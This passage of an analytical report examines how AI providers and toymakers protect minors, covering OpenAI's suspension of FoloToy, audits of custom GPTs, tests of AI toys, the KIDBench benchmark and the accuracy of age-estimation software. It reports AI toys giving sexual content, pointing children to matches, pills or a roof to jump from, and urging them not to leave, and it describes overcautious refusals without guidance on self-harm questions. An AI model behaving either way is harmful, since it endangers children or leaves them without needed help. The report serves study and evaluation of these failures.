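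Several explanations fit that statement. Alilo may have bought access through another company, perhaps one that sells ready-made voice chatbots to toymakers. It may have had an account under a name that OpenAI did not connect with the toy, or its advertising may have been wrong. If a middleman was involved, the usage policy still formally applied, but Alilo may never have seen it, and OpenAI's direct customer may not have known about the toy. Daily Voice reports that Alilo charges $4.99 a month for the chatbot, so parents were paying for a service whose supplier they could not identify.

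Detecting violations is also harder when the provider keeps no records. A classifier can label messages as they pass through, even for a customer whose messages OpenAI has agreed not to log. But without the text, a reviewer can't check whether a flagged reply came from a bedtime story or a novelist's draft, and the search for an unusual sentence would find nothing. Keeping the text, however, creates a risk that it will be exposed. In January 2026 the AI toy company Bondu left about 50,000 records of conversations with its toys open to the public, according to Antipov. A provider that logged every child's conversations for safety reasons would hold a much larger collection.

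With an open-weight model the provider has no traffic to classify, so detection depends on the toymaker, the shop or an outside tester.

### Policing a store that the provider runs itself

OpenAI has none of these excuses with its GPT Store, where users publish custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT they have set up with their own instructions. OpenAI hosts the conversations, holds the instructions and decides what the store may list.

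Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, audited 782 romantic, cybersecurity and academic custom GPTs for compliance with OpenAI's usage policies. Their software collected the GPTs from OpenAI's store and wrote prompts for each one to draw out a breach of a particular rule. A language model then judged the replies. The automated method scored 0.975 out of 1 when tested against hand-labelled conversations, on a measure that penalises both missed violations and false alarms.

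The audit found signs of non-compliance in 58.7% of the GPTs, and the popular ones were no more compliant than the rest. OpenAI's rules at the time barred GPTs devoted to romantic companionship, and a reviewer could have rejected many of them just by reading their descriptions.

Rodriguez and colleagues also made a comparison with the base models, the models underneath the custom instructions, which matters more for a duty delegated to deployers. They found that most of the problems came from the base models and that the people who customised them had added relatively little. Suspending those people would not have removed the behaviour, because the next person to build on the same model would have inherited it. A toymaker may be in the same position if it writes sensible instructions and the model drifts from them after an hour.

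The audit tested general policy and included no products made for minors. The prompts were designed to cause violations, and the GPTs came from three categories that raise particular policy questions, so the 58.7% figure is not an estimate for the whole store. OpenAI has also since replaced the models. The finding that should carry over is that OpenAI could have inspected these products, yet many that broke its rules were still available.

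### FoloToy's suspension and return

OpenAI's action against FoloToy is the best-documented case of a provider punishing a deployer over minors.

- **14 November 2025.** PIRG announced that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, following PIRG's report on Kumma. FoloToy withdrew the bear and the rest of its AI range, according to Tafani (2025), in *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM*, which reproduces a CNN report.
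- **24 November.** FoloToy began selling its toys again. It said it had strengthened its safeguards during "a full week of rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement", a statement that Must Share News' *S’pore firm’s AI teddy back on shelves after suspension for giving advice* quotes.
- **That same week.** FoloToy's customer portal offered two versions of GPT-5.1, then OpenAI's newest model, as Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, reported. Gizmodo found the company's website describing its toys as "powered by GPT-4o". By 27 November the website named Coze, a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, according to eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*.
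- **March 2026.** FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1. OpenAI told PIRG that the company's access remained revoked.

The evidence was too weak to support the headline on Landymore's November article, which said that OpenAI had restored access. Neither company answered when asked whether OpenAI had lifted the suspension, and a menu option does not prove that the connection works. OpenAI's reply in March suggests that it had not restored access. The three descriptions of Kumma's model needn't all be false, since Coze is a platform for building chatbots and such a platform can offer more than one model. But a parent can't rely on any of them if the company's own pages name three different sources for its toy's replies within a week.

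OpenAI acted quickly once it had PIRG's findings. The suspension's effect on FoloToy is harder to judge, and the publicity may well have hurt the company more. FoloToy itself chose to withdraw the toys, and they were back on sale ten days after PIRG announced the suspension. Its portal already let customers switch between models from different companies, so it still had a product after losing one supplier. If the website was accurate, ByteDance's platform was powering a bear that OpenAI had cut off less than two weeks before.

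Weak checks at sign-up also make suspension less effective, since a suspended toymaker could try to sign up again with a colleague's name and card. There is no public evidence that FoloToy did so. To make a suspension last, a provider would have to check new accounts against the people, payment details and websites connected with closed ones. Asking applicants what product they intend to build would give the provider another detail to compare.

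### Toys that are already in the house

By suspending an account, a provider can stop its model from answering in every home at once, because a toy has to contact the provider's servers for each reply. When Walmart or Amazon removes a listing, nothing changes for families who have already bought the toy. Antipov points out that taking the Pixie-Paw off sale did not amount to a recall, and that there was little information on whether anyone had corrected its software. The coalition that wrote to Amazon and eBay asked them to warn earlier buyers and offer refunds, Daily Voice reports.

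Suspension is a blunt measure because it stops harmless conversations as well as harmful ones. It also leaves parents with an expensive toy that no longer talks unless the toymaker finds a replacement model. The replacement may be a model that nobody has tested in the bear. A provider could respond more gradually by blocking sexual content for that account, requiring a stricter system prompt or limiting the length of conversations. Anthropic's guidelines already include one such step, a request to add safeguards. In FoloToy's case, suspension was the only measure OpenAI announced.

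### No figures on enforcement

No provider appears to publish how many deployers it has audited, warned or suspended for failing to protect minors. Anthropic says it audits deployers periodically, and OpenAI says it takes enforcement action, but neither gives figures. FoloToy's suspension became public because PIRG had prompted and announced it.

A count of suspensions alone would not be enough to judge a provider. Ten suspensions could reflect careful policing of 50 children's products or neglect of 5,000. A useful report would also give the number of deployers known to serve minors, the share of them that the provider tested in the past year, and the usual delay between the first flagged conversation and a response. It would separate violations the provider found itself from those that journalists or consumer groups brought to it. A provider that has never asked its customers whether they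 serve minors would struggle to count the deployers that do.

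## Whether deployers' safeguards work in conversation with minors

If providers seldom find violations themselves, a child depends mostly on the deployer's safeguards. Several kinds are available, and even a small company can afford most of them, but all of them can fail on ordinary questions.

### One question on its way through a talking bear

Suppose a seven-year-old asks a talking toy bear what would happen if she ate Grandma's tablets. A good reply would tell her that medicine can make children very ill, that she should leave it alone, and that she should go straight to an adult if she has already swallowed any.

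A talking toy first has to use speech recognition to turn a child's words into text. Murray and colleagues found that the robot Miko 3 sometimes misheard its own name as "CS GO", a shooting game for players aged 17 and over, and then talked about the game, even with the user's age set to five. If the software transcribes "tablets" as "tables", every later safeguard checks the wrong question.

**Input classifier.** OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the company's free moderation service, which scores text for unsafe content. The girl's question isn't sexual or violent, and it sounds like curiosity, so a general-purpose classifier may well let it through. A deployer could block every mention of medicine, but that would also stop a child from telling the bear that Grandma is ill.

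If the deployer's system prompt only describes a cheerful bear character, the model has to infer the user's age. A better prompt would give her age and explain how to handle questions about medicine. Even then, everything else in the conversation also influences the model's response, and the deployer can't foresee every question.

An output classifier, which checks the model's reply, would probably catch encouragement to take the tablets. It could easily miss a remark that people keep them in the bathroom cabinet, which is harmless to most adults. A voice product that starts speaking early to avoid a pause may have said half the reply before the classifier has checked the rest.

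**Topic limits.** OpenAI suggests that deployers replace free text with a menu where possible, or choose each answer from a validated set. A bear that can only play forty recorded stories will never give bad advice about tablets, but it also can't hold the conversations the parents bought it for. Looser limits are easier to get around. If the bear may discuss only stories, the girl can ask what happens when the rabbit in the story eats the tablets.

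OpenAI advises having a person check outputs before use "wherever possible". A teacher can check a worksheet before the class sees it, but nobody can approve each reply in a live conversation. Staff can read flagged conversations afterwards, which may help children who use the system later.

Two of the three toys in Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), Grem and Bondu, give parents written transcripts, while Miko 3 does not. A transcript helps a child only if a parent reads it in time. An alert would be quicker, but the software has to recognise that a question is serious. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that Bondu told one tester where to find unsafe objects or chemicals at home. It said to ask a grown-up before touching sharp kitchen objects, but it did not flag the exchange as a possible sign of self-harm.

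Adding more of these layers helps less than it might seem to, because several miss the same dangers. If the input classifier, the output classifier and the alert all use a definition of danger written for adults, all three will miss the danger a bathroom cabinet poses to a minor.

### Ready-made safeguards from the providers

Anthropic may supply deployers with a child-safety system prompt. This would have an advantage over a prompt written by a toymaker, because Anthropic could test it on each new model and revise it when the model's behaviour changed. But one prompt is unlikely to suit every minor, and deployers have to write their own if Anthropic hasn't supplied one.

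OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced a pack of written policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, the company's open-weight safety classifier. The deployer supplies a policy in plain language along with the message, and the model reasons about whether the message breaks it, whereas many classifiers learn a fixed set of categories in training. Deployers can therefore tighten a rule by editing its text, and they can use the policies to filter live conversations or check old ones.

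The pack covers six subjects:

- graphic violence
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals and behaviours
- dangerous activities and challenges
- romantic or violent roleplay
- age-restricted goods and services

The pack's policies closely match the harms to minors that OpenAI's usage policy forbids, so deployers can use them to turn the contract's prohibitions into a working filter. The main omission is self-harm. The usage policy lists it as unsuitable for minors, but the pack's first release has no separate policy on it, so a deployer would need a general classifier or a rule of its own. The pack is also written for teenagers, and a filter for "dangerous activities and challenges" may not flag a small child's question about pills.

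OpenAI calls the pack "a starting point", says it does not reflect all of the company's internal safeguards, and urges deployers to combine it with other measures. The announcement gives no figures on how accurately the classifier applies the policies. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which advised on the pack, said in the announcement that the policies help set a "meaningful safety floor". The policies can do this only in products whose makers install them.

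The classifier is better for privacy than the moderation service. It is open-weight, so a deployer can run it on its own servers and check children's messages without sending them to another company. But the deployer has to pay for a second model, and the child may wait a little longer for each reply.

### Do OpenAI's under-18 principles cover other companies' products?

OpenAI has fuller rules for how its models should treat teenagers, but they seem to apply only to ChatGPT. The rules are in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes the new under-18 principles as a guide to how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17. In them, OpenAI commits to putting teenagers' safety first even when that conflicts with other goals, encouraging them to seek support offline, treating them neither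 as small children nor as adults, and being open about what to expect.

ChatGPT's protections for minors start when there are signs that the user may be a minor, such as an age given at sign-up, a parent's settings or OpenAI's age prediction. A homework app that another company builds on the API has none of these signals unless that company creates its own.

The edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) from two months earlier covers all the models behind the company's products, including those on the API. A model trained to follow the under-18 principles might therefore well apply them once a deployer's system prompt mentions that the user is fifteen. But OpenAI did not promise this in its announcement, and the earlier edition notes that in API products the model cannot know whether there is an end user separate from the deployer. When OpenAI addressed deployers in March 2026, it mentioned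 the principles as background and gave deployers the separate policy pack.

A deployer should therefore assume that it must ask for teenage protections itself. The principles help a toymaker even less, because they don't cover children under 13.

### What happened when testers talked to the toys

PIRG has published the most detailed tests of finished products. Murray and colleagues bought four toys for the first round, in November 2025, but one, Robot MINI, could not stay connected to the internet. They asked the other three about guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. They also asked about sex, drugs and violence, both early in a conversation and after 10 minutes to an hour. The researchers judged the replies themselves and did not report how many were acceptable.

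In short exchanges, the toys did not differ much on mature topics, and even the two stricter ones gave a little information about dangerous objects. With the user's age set to five, Miko 3 said where to find matches and plastic bags, while Curio's Grok said only where to find the bags.

Differences between them appeared in longer conversations. In one, a researcher chatted with Kumma about the cartoon Peppa Pig and ideas for a date, then brought up a sexual term. The bear gave advice about communication, trust and consent that would have been responsible if given to an adult. In its next reply, it listed sexual practices and asked what the user would like to try. A filter that checked only for crude or violent language could have allowed much of this because the tone stayed polite throughout.

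The toy Grok would talk about the glory of dying in battle in Norse myth, but even in a long session it refused to answer when a researcher asked whether they would have weapons as a Norse warrior. Miko 3 forgot nearly everything between questions, so a user could not lead it step by step towards a forbidden subject, though this may not have been meant as a safeguard. When a researcher told it that his favourite colour was blue and then asked what his favourite colour was, he got no answer. A short memory makes a toy duller, but it is a cheap protection for a toymaker that cannot afford much testing.

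Murray and colleagues thought that at least three of the four toys relied partly on OpenAI's technology. If so, much of the difference between the toys probably came from what their makers had added. That is only an inference, since neither Curio nor Miko made clear which model produced its toy's answers.

Long use would be risky even if safeguards never weakened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reply in 1,000 is seriously unsuitable and that a toy gives 60 replies an hour. The chance of at least one such reply is about 6% in one hour (1 − 0.999⁶⁰) and about 83% over 30 hours, which is an hour a day for a month. A tester who spends an afternoon with the toy could easily miss a fault that most regular users would encounter within weeks. The risk is higher if the safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on.

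PIRG published a second set of tests in December 2025. The problems they exposed included the misuse of AI companies' models, according to Harding (2025) in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex* reports that several toys in PIRG's research gave users inappropriate, dangerous or explicit information. NBC's reporters also bought and tested five toys, including Miko 3, a FoloToy sunflower and the Alilo bunny. They reported that AI toys had repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points, which a toymaker's list of unsafe subjects for children probably wouldn't include.

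### What the 27% figure measures

Common Sense Media's January 2026 assessment is one of the few tests of AI toys to measure how often their replies are inappropriate. Its researchers tested Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 through child accounts with ages from 6 to 13. They asked prepared questions and also played freely with the toys, then rated the replies against the organisation's own rubric. They judged 27% of the outputs inappropriate. These included content about self-harm and drugs, risky advice and unsafe roleplay.

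The researchers chose some of the questions to probe sensitive subjects, and a different mix would have produced a different percentage. The 27% figure therefore doesn't measure how often a toy would reply inappropriately to a child in ordinary play. In their account of the methods, the researchers don't state how many outputs they rated or whether a second person checked the ratings. The result is best read as evidence that child-specific filters let through a lot of inappropriate content when testers try to elicit it.

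Common Sense Media contrasts its 27% with a survey in which only 4% of parents whose children use AI toys reported an inappropriate remark, and concludes that the real rate is much higher. But both figures could be accurate, because the first is a share of replies and the second is a share of parents. The more important finding is that 33% of these parents weren't sure whether their child's toy had said anything inappropriate, which makes them a weak check on the toy's maker.

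Miko 3 had been fairly cautious in PIRG's tests. But Education Week reports that when a Common Sense Media tester posing as a child asked for a good place to jump from, the toy suggested "your roof or a window" and told the tester to be safe. "Jump", "roof" and "window" are ordinary words that would not appear on a list of banned topics. A toy can handle every question about knives well and still fail on one its maker did not anticipate.

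Both groups also found a problem with how AI toys encourage emotional attachment. Grok and Miko 3 sometimes discouraged PIRG's researchers from leaving, and Miko 3 told one of them that it would be very sad if they went. Content filters hardly catch such remarks because they contain no sex, violence or drugs. Common Sense Media rated AI toys an unacceptable risk largely because they are designed to form emotional bonds with children. The group everyone.ai, which also advised OpenAI on its teen policies, wrote an extra policy on exclusivity and overreliance to address this sort of behaviour.

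### A year later

PIRG's latest round, in November 2026, covered seven toys. Two of them, the GoLabs panda and the Alilo bunny, gave sexually explicit answers, and Daily Voice reports that their filters became less reliable as the conversations went on. The panda also explained how to light a match. Carley (2026) reports in *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* that another toy, the Ebloma ILY yeti, directed young children to batteries and plastic bags.

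In PIRG's first round of tests, one toy in three was sexually explicit in conversation, and in the latest round two in seven were. These figures don't establish a trend, because PIRG tested few toys and chose them by hand. The toys it tested twice are more informative. Kumma had improved by the second test, but the Alilo bunny had not.

### Thirteen models and a seven-year-old

Benchmarks make it easier than product tests do to separate a model from the safeguards around it, because researchers control the instructions each model receives, while product testers see only the finished toy. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) built KIDBench, a benchmark for children aged 7 to 11, and tested 13 models on it. Most were open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and the rest were DeepSeek-V4-Flash and smaller commercial models from OpenAI,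 Anthropic and Google. None is among the strongest models now on sale, but a toymaker that needs quick, cheap replies might well choose one.

The researchers wrote 500 questions on subjects such as bullying, self-harm, physical health and online privacy, and tested each model on them in three ways. In the first, nothing showed that the user was a child. In the second, the wording hinted at it, for example by mentioning a school friend's drawing. In the third, the question had no hint, but the system prompt included one sentence stating that the model was responding to a child aged 7 to 11. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including safety, suitability for the age group, emotional support and sensible boundaries.

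Without any sign of a child, the models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31. Hints raised scores by 0.89 points on average, and the single sentence about age raised them by 1.67. With that sentence, every model scored above 3.8, higher than any model had scored without a sign of a child. The best, Qwen-3.6-27B, reached 4.98.

This comparison is partly circular, because a model with no reason to suspect a child will naturally write for an adult, and the judge marked it down for doing so. The judge's labels for the faults in the 6,500 answers with no sign of a child reflect this. An answer could have more than one fault.

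| Fault | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Unsuited to the child's stage of development | 88.0% |
| Insufficient safeguarding | 79.6% |
| Lack of emotional support | 32.5% |
| Refusal without guidance | 25.1% |
| Enabling harm or escalating inappropriately | 13.5% |
| Factual error | 3.4% |

Most of the faults came from answers aimed at the wrong person, and a toymaker can easily correct much of this with a sentence. Hints in the child's own words were less dependable. They reduced most kinds of fault, but harmful enabling and escalation fell only from 13.5% to 10.2%, and factual errors rose to 7.6%. Deployers shouldn't rely on the model to infer who is speaking from a few childish phrases.

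English results may not carry over to other languages. Models scored significantly lower on the same questions in Urdu than in English, and some of the smaller models did particularly poorly. A toymaker that tests its bear only in English could sell one that performs noticeably worse in other languages.

### Whether the instructions hold over several turns

Arif and colleagues also ran 100 five-question conversations with each model. A second AI model played the child and asked follow-up questions that gradually pushed towards a set goal, such as an explanation unsuited to a child's age. Three people checked 100 of its questions and rated 70% clearly childlike, 26% childlike with minor problems and 4% not childlike.

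Quality tended to fall over the five turns. Telling the model the child's age raised the scores but did not significantly slow the decline. The stronger models, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, stayed fairly steady, while several smaller or older ones got worse in every setting. A deployer can therefore improve the first answer with a good system prompt, but how much quality falls by the fifth seems to depend more on the model it chooses.

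The researchers also report a "peak quality drop", the score of the first answer minus the lowest of the four later scores. The average drop was as high as 0.959 points. This measure exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the lowest of four later scores would usually fall below the first even if scores only varied at random. The trend across all five answers is better evidence, and it also shows a decline for the weaker models.

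The models in these conversations gave worse answers over time mainly because they fell back on generic refusals and became less supportive. Harmful content did not generally increase. Kumma, by contrast, became more and more willing to talk. The difference may come from the models, the topics or the length of the sessions, since five questions take a few minutes and some of PIRG's conversations lasted an hour. A deployer that watches only for forbidden content in long conversations would miss the decline that the benchmark found.

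The benchmark's main weakness is its judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Arif and colleagues chose it after comparing it with other models on 100 answers, and it was the strictest of them. But nobody has calibrated its scores against those of human experts. It may also favour answers from DeepSeek models, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored highest when there was no sign of a child. Small differences in score should not decide which model a toymaker buys, but a gain of 1.67 points on a five-point scale is unlikely to be a product of the judge's scoring bias.

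In the same project, the researchers trained a small classifier, KIDGuardLlama, to reproduce the larger judge's scores, which gives a rough idea of how well a small model can apply a detailed child-safety policy. It matched the judge's score exactly 79.7% of the time and came within one point 96.1% of the time. That is good enough to find most bad answers with little compute. However, the test measured agreement with another AI model, so any consistent mistake the classifier learned from the judge would count as correct.

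Other benchmarks measure different things. According to a survey by Arif and colleagues, MinorBench (2025) focuses on risky content and whether models refuse, while Safe-Child-LLM uses adversarial prompts and also scores refusals. CAREBench covers grooming, manipulation and emotional dependency, and KORA simulates conversations with several age groups, with and without a prompt that mentions the child. A model that refuses readily could do well on a benchmark that rewards refusal and badly on KIDBench, so a provider that advertises a high "child safety" score should explain which behaviour produced it.

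### When refusing is the failure

A toy that answered every difficult question with "ask a grown-up" would pass most tests of inappropriate content. Murray and colleagues credited Grok and Miko 3 with stronger guardrails partly because both toys deflected so often. Deflection is about right when a five-year-old asks about cocaine, but a fifteen-year-old who asks a study app how long emergency contraception stays effective may need an answer that night and may not have an adult she is willing to ask.

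In KIDBench, refusals were most common on questions about self-harm, where they could do the most damage. The judge found that 83.8% of answers to these questions were refusals without adequate guidance. If the bear tells a child only that it can't discuss the subject, a filter would record a success because the child received no graphic content. A better answer would be warm and simple, and would help the child reach someone.

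"Tell a trusted adult" can be bad advice when a parent or relative might be the one causing harm. Arif and colleagues examined 65 answers to questions about such situations. They found that 24.6% recommended a parent or family member without qualification, and only 30.8% explicitly suggested an adult who was not involved. A toymaker that writes one stock reply for all difficult subjects will make the same mistake with children whose relatives may be harming them.

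Deployers have an incentive to refuse too much. If a toy gives an explicit answer, it can make the news and its maker can be suspended, but nobody publishes a report when a teenager gives up and closes the app. In its *Model Spec*, OpenAI justifies giving deployers broad freedom partly by arguing that those with overly restrictive rules will be less competitive. That argument is weak for children's products because the buyer is usually a parent or a school, while the child gets the refusals. OpenAI also commits to giving users of its own products easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, but only encourages deployers to do the same.

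A good policy for a product used by minors would list what the model must answer as well as what it must avoid, and testers would need to score both. The PIRG and Common Sense Media tests were designed mainly to find harmful replies, so a toy's good result does not show that it would help a child in trouble.

### A safer model or a safer product?

Providers could make more of this behaviour a default, so that it no longer depends on each toymaker's skill. A default protects children whose toys come from careless companies, and the provider can correct it in thousands of products at once. It also addresses the problem that Rodriguez and colleagues traced to the underlying models in OpenAI's store.

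Training can change a model's default behaviour. Arif and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on about 22,000 answers that had received full marks from their AI judge. Three people compared its answers to 90 questions with those of Qwen-3.6-27B, the best performer in the main test. They preferred the small model in 162 of 270 judgements, or 60%, and the larger one in 98. The sample is modest, but human preferences are a useful check because the same AI judge influenced both the training and the automatic scores.

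Most users of a general model are adults, and a model that treated everyone as a seven-year-old would be useless to a nurse asking about overdoses. A homework app loses little if the model refuses explicit roleplay by default, but explaining medicine to every user at a child's level would make the model much less useful to adults. The right answer to a question like one about Grandma's tablets depends on who is asking, and the deployer is usually the only company that knows.

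Combining the two approaches would suit this division better than using either alone. The deployer would declare its product's age range, such as four to seven, and the provider would apply protections that it had tested for that age group and that the deployer could not switch off. OpenAI's *Model Spec* already allows for such rules. It gives a deployer's instructions less authority than "system"-level rules, which only OpenAI can write and which can vary with the user's age. Offering age-based protections to toymakers would require new work on children under 13, but not a new way of controlling the model.

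Deployers would still have to test long conversations on the actual toy, limit its memory, and decide what a parent should see. A declaration by product would work much better for a teddy bear than for a general chat app, where a nurse and a twelve-year-old may ask the same question about medication.

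## How well a product can tell which users are minors

A general chat app can give a nurse and a twelve-year-old different answers about medication only if it can tell them apart. Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age or age range. A deployer can ask for a birth date, estimate age from a face, infer it from behaviour, inspect an identity document, or rely on the age a phone's app store already holds. The cheaper methods are easy to fool or unreliable for teenagers, and the most accurate method collects the most personal data.

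### Missed minors and flagged adults

A product can mistake a minor for an adult and give her the adult version, or mistake an adult for a minor and restrict or block his access until he proves his age. A stricter check misses fewer minors but flags more adults, so readers can't judge how well a company's system works if the company reports only one of these errors.

Companies that sell age estimation often quote the mean absolute error, which is the average gap in years between the estimated age and the true one. Suppose a system guesses that three 17-year-olds are 15, 17 and 22. It is wrong by 2, 0 and 5 years, so its mean absolute error is 2.3 years. A second system that guesses 15, 15 and 14 for them has the same mean absolute error. But with a threshold of 18, the first system lets one of the three into the adult version and the second lets in none.

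Because age estimates are often a few years out, many products add a buffer above the legal age. Under the Challenge 25 rule, anyone who appears to be 25 or over passes, and everyone else has to prove their age in another way. A 17-year-old then gets through only if the system overestimates her age by about eight years. The drawback is that most 20-year-olds also have to do a second check.

### Asking for a birth date

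The simplest method is to ask users to type their birth date. This gives the product an exact age, collects little data and works on any device. But a fifteen-year-old who wants the adult version can type an earlier year, so the check mostly stops honest minors. In March 2026 Common Sense Media found that Claude, which Anthropic restricts to adults, still relied on users to report their own age.

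Asking for a birth date works better when users gain nothing by lying. If a homework app uses age only to choose how simply to explain photosynthesis, a fourteen-year-old has little reason to claim to be thirty. The method is least reliable in products whose adult version offers something teenagers want, which is also where it matters most. Deployers may also have a legal reason not to ask, because a child who types her real age can give the company actual knowledge of her age under COPPA.

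### Estimating age from a face

In facial age estimation, the user takes a selfie, software trained on photographs of people of known age estimates the user's age, and the product compares the estimate with its age threshold. The check doesn't require the user's identity, so the product can delete the photo at once, though users have to trust that it does. The method excludes anyone who doesn't have a working camera or is unwilling to photograph their face.

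The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an ongoing public test of this software. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) used about eleven million photos from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. The August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms. The table shows how four of them did on photos taken in immigration offices, with pass marks of 25 and 28.

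| Algorithm | 17-year-olds passed, mark at 25 | 17-year-olds passed, mark at 28 | Adults sent for another check, mark at 25 | Adults sent for another check, mark at 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (second entry) | 1.9% | 0.7% | 14.0% | 19.4% |
| Regula | 2.4% | 0.5% | 12.6% | 19.0% |
| Yoti (third entry) | 6.7% | 1.9% | 9.2% | 15.2% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu | 52.2% | 26.3% | 4.8% | 10.7% |

The choice of supplier matters at least as much as the choice of method. With the age threshold set at 25, the Hangzhuo AIlu algorithm passed more than half of 17-year-olds, while Idemia's passed about one in fifty. A deployer that buys the cheapest service without looking at these results could get an ineffective check. Younger teenagers are easier to catch: Regula's algorithm passed 2.4% of 17-year-olds but only 0.1% of 14-year-olds.

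The figures for adults probably understate the inconvenience for a typical chat app. NIST gives equal weight to every age from 18 to 71, so people aged 18 to 24 count for only 13% of the total (7 of 54 years). With a threshold of 25, a good algorithm sends most of that group for another check but few people over 30. An app whose adult users are mostly students could therefore have to ask most of them for further proof of age.

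The best of these systems seem to be improving slowly. In NIST's May 2026 results, an algorithm from Dermalog passed the smallest share of underage people in the Challenge 25 test, at 1.7%, give or take one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. That is close to Idemia's earlier 1.9%, although the two figures may not cover the same ages. Progress is clearer over a longer period. Hanaoka and colleagues report that the best mean absolute error on one set of visa photos fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024.

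### Why 13 and 16 are harder than 18

Usage policies and privacy laws also set age thresholds at 13, and Australia sets one at 16 for social media. NIST's tests on visa photos of Mexican children give some idea of how accurately software estimates age near these thresholds. Regula's algorithm had a mean absolute error of 1.7 years for 13-year-olds and 2.2 years for 16-year-olds. Its estimate was within a year of the true age for 37% of the 13-year-olds and 29% of the 16-year-olds. Viante.AI's algorithm was off by an average of 6.2 years for 16-year-olds.

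NIST also tests whether software can pick out 13- to 16-year-olds, as the operator of a chat room for teenagers might want to. In October 2024 the leading algorithm, from the British company Yoti, correctly identified 57% of them and let in 8.3% of children aged 8 to 12, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. A system that turned away 43 of every 100 eligible teenagers would have been close to useless without another way to check their ages. Companies have since submitted better algorithms.

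A buffer doesn't help much at these ages. Challenge 25 adds seven years to the legal age of 18. A service for over-13s that did the same would pass only people who looked at least 20 and would ask nearly every teenager for other proof. An adult who fails a face check can usually show a driving licence, but many 13-year-olds have no document they could show an app, and those who do may need a parent to find it.

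### Some faces are harder to judge

Error rates also depend on sex and ethnicity. NIST uses region of birth as a rough substitute for ethnicity. With the mark at 25, Regula's algorithm passed about 7% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa, 2% of girls born in Eastern Europe and no boys born in Eastern Europe. Yoti's third entry passed about 12% of girls born in East Asia and 0.6% of boys born in Eastern Europe. The samples for some of these groups are small, but most algorithms pass more girls than boys. In the presentation *FATE*, Hanaoka (2025) put the mean absolute error at 1.8 years for East European men and 3.3 years for East African women, the best and worst of the groups.

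A company that tests its age check mainly on white boys could therefore greatly overestimate how well it protects minors. The gaps are narrowing, at least for some suppliers. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that in February 2026 an algorithm from ROC had a mean absolute error of 2.5 years for South Asian women, the lowest of any entry.

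Age estimates can also vary between photos of the same person. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the algorithms on pictures that the artist Noah Kalina took of his own face every day for years. Even the steadiest algorithms had errors that varied by about two years, although Kalina's pose and camera hardly changed for long periods. In a one-minute video of one of the researchers, the estimates moved when he talked, smiled or frowned, and tended to rise when he wore thick-rimmed glasses. Most algorithms also did worse on webcam pictures from border crossings than on office photographs of the same people, and a teenager's bedroom selfie is probably more like the webcam picture.

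NIST's tests leave out disguises, make-up and other attempts to deceive the software, and they use one photo per decision. A product that allows unlimited attempts will probably pass more minors than these rates suggest, because a borderline user may eventually get an estimate above the age limit. Deployers need to limit repeat attempts and check that the camera is filming a live person. NIST's figures don't measure how well any supplier does these two things.

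### Australia's trial

The Australian government commissioned a broader test, the Age Assurance Technology Trial, as it prepared to bar under-16s from social media. The trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 suppliers, including some that estimate age from hand movements. The government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* presents the result as proof that age assurance is "practical and achievable".

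That conclusion is reasonable if it means that working products exist, but it is less reassuring about users near the age limit. According to Identity Week's *Australia's under 16 social media ban*, the trial's report accepts that errors are inevitable on either side of 16 and that companies will need other methods to correct them. Biometric Update's *Age assurance tech trial highlights providers for verification, estimation* notes that the report also acknowledges problems at the 13-and-over threshold.

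Particle.news' *Australia's Age Assurance Trial Finds Tech Viable*, an early summary of the trial, reports a more favorable figure. It says that face scans came within 18 months of the true age 85% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with NIST's results for Mexican teenagers, where one of the stronger algorithms was within a year for only about a third of them. Live, well-lit selfies may be easier to judge than visa photos, and the two tests used different people and different margins. But the Australian figure was preliminary, so a deployer would be safer planning around NIST's. Even if the 85% is right, the estimates for 15 in every 100 people are off by more than 18 months, which is enough to make many 15-year-olds appear to be 16 or older.

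The trial's findings on fairness are also in dispute. The main report, the Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part A*, says in its headline findings that systems performed "broadly consistently" across demographic groups, including Indigenous people. But *Part D*, the volume on age estimation, says the underrepresentation of Indigenous people remains a challenge for suppliers. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis* reports that the Guardian analysed the trial's data and concluded that the estimation software was less accurate for people of Indigenous or south-east Asian background. NIST's results make the Guardian's conclusion more plausible, because they show large differences between groups for nearly every algorithm.

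The Free Speech Union of Australia, a campaign group, objects that the 1,200-page report had only one peer reviewer, whom the trial team appointed, and that some members of the project resigned in protest. These objections don't show that the measurements are wrong, but they matter because, as the group points out, Australia's online safety regulator has relied on the trial in its guidance to companies.

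### Inferring age from behaviour

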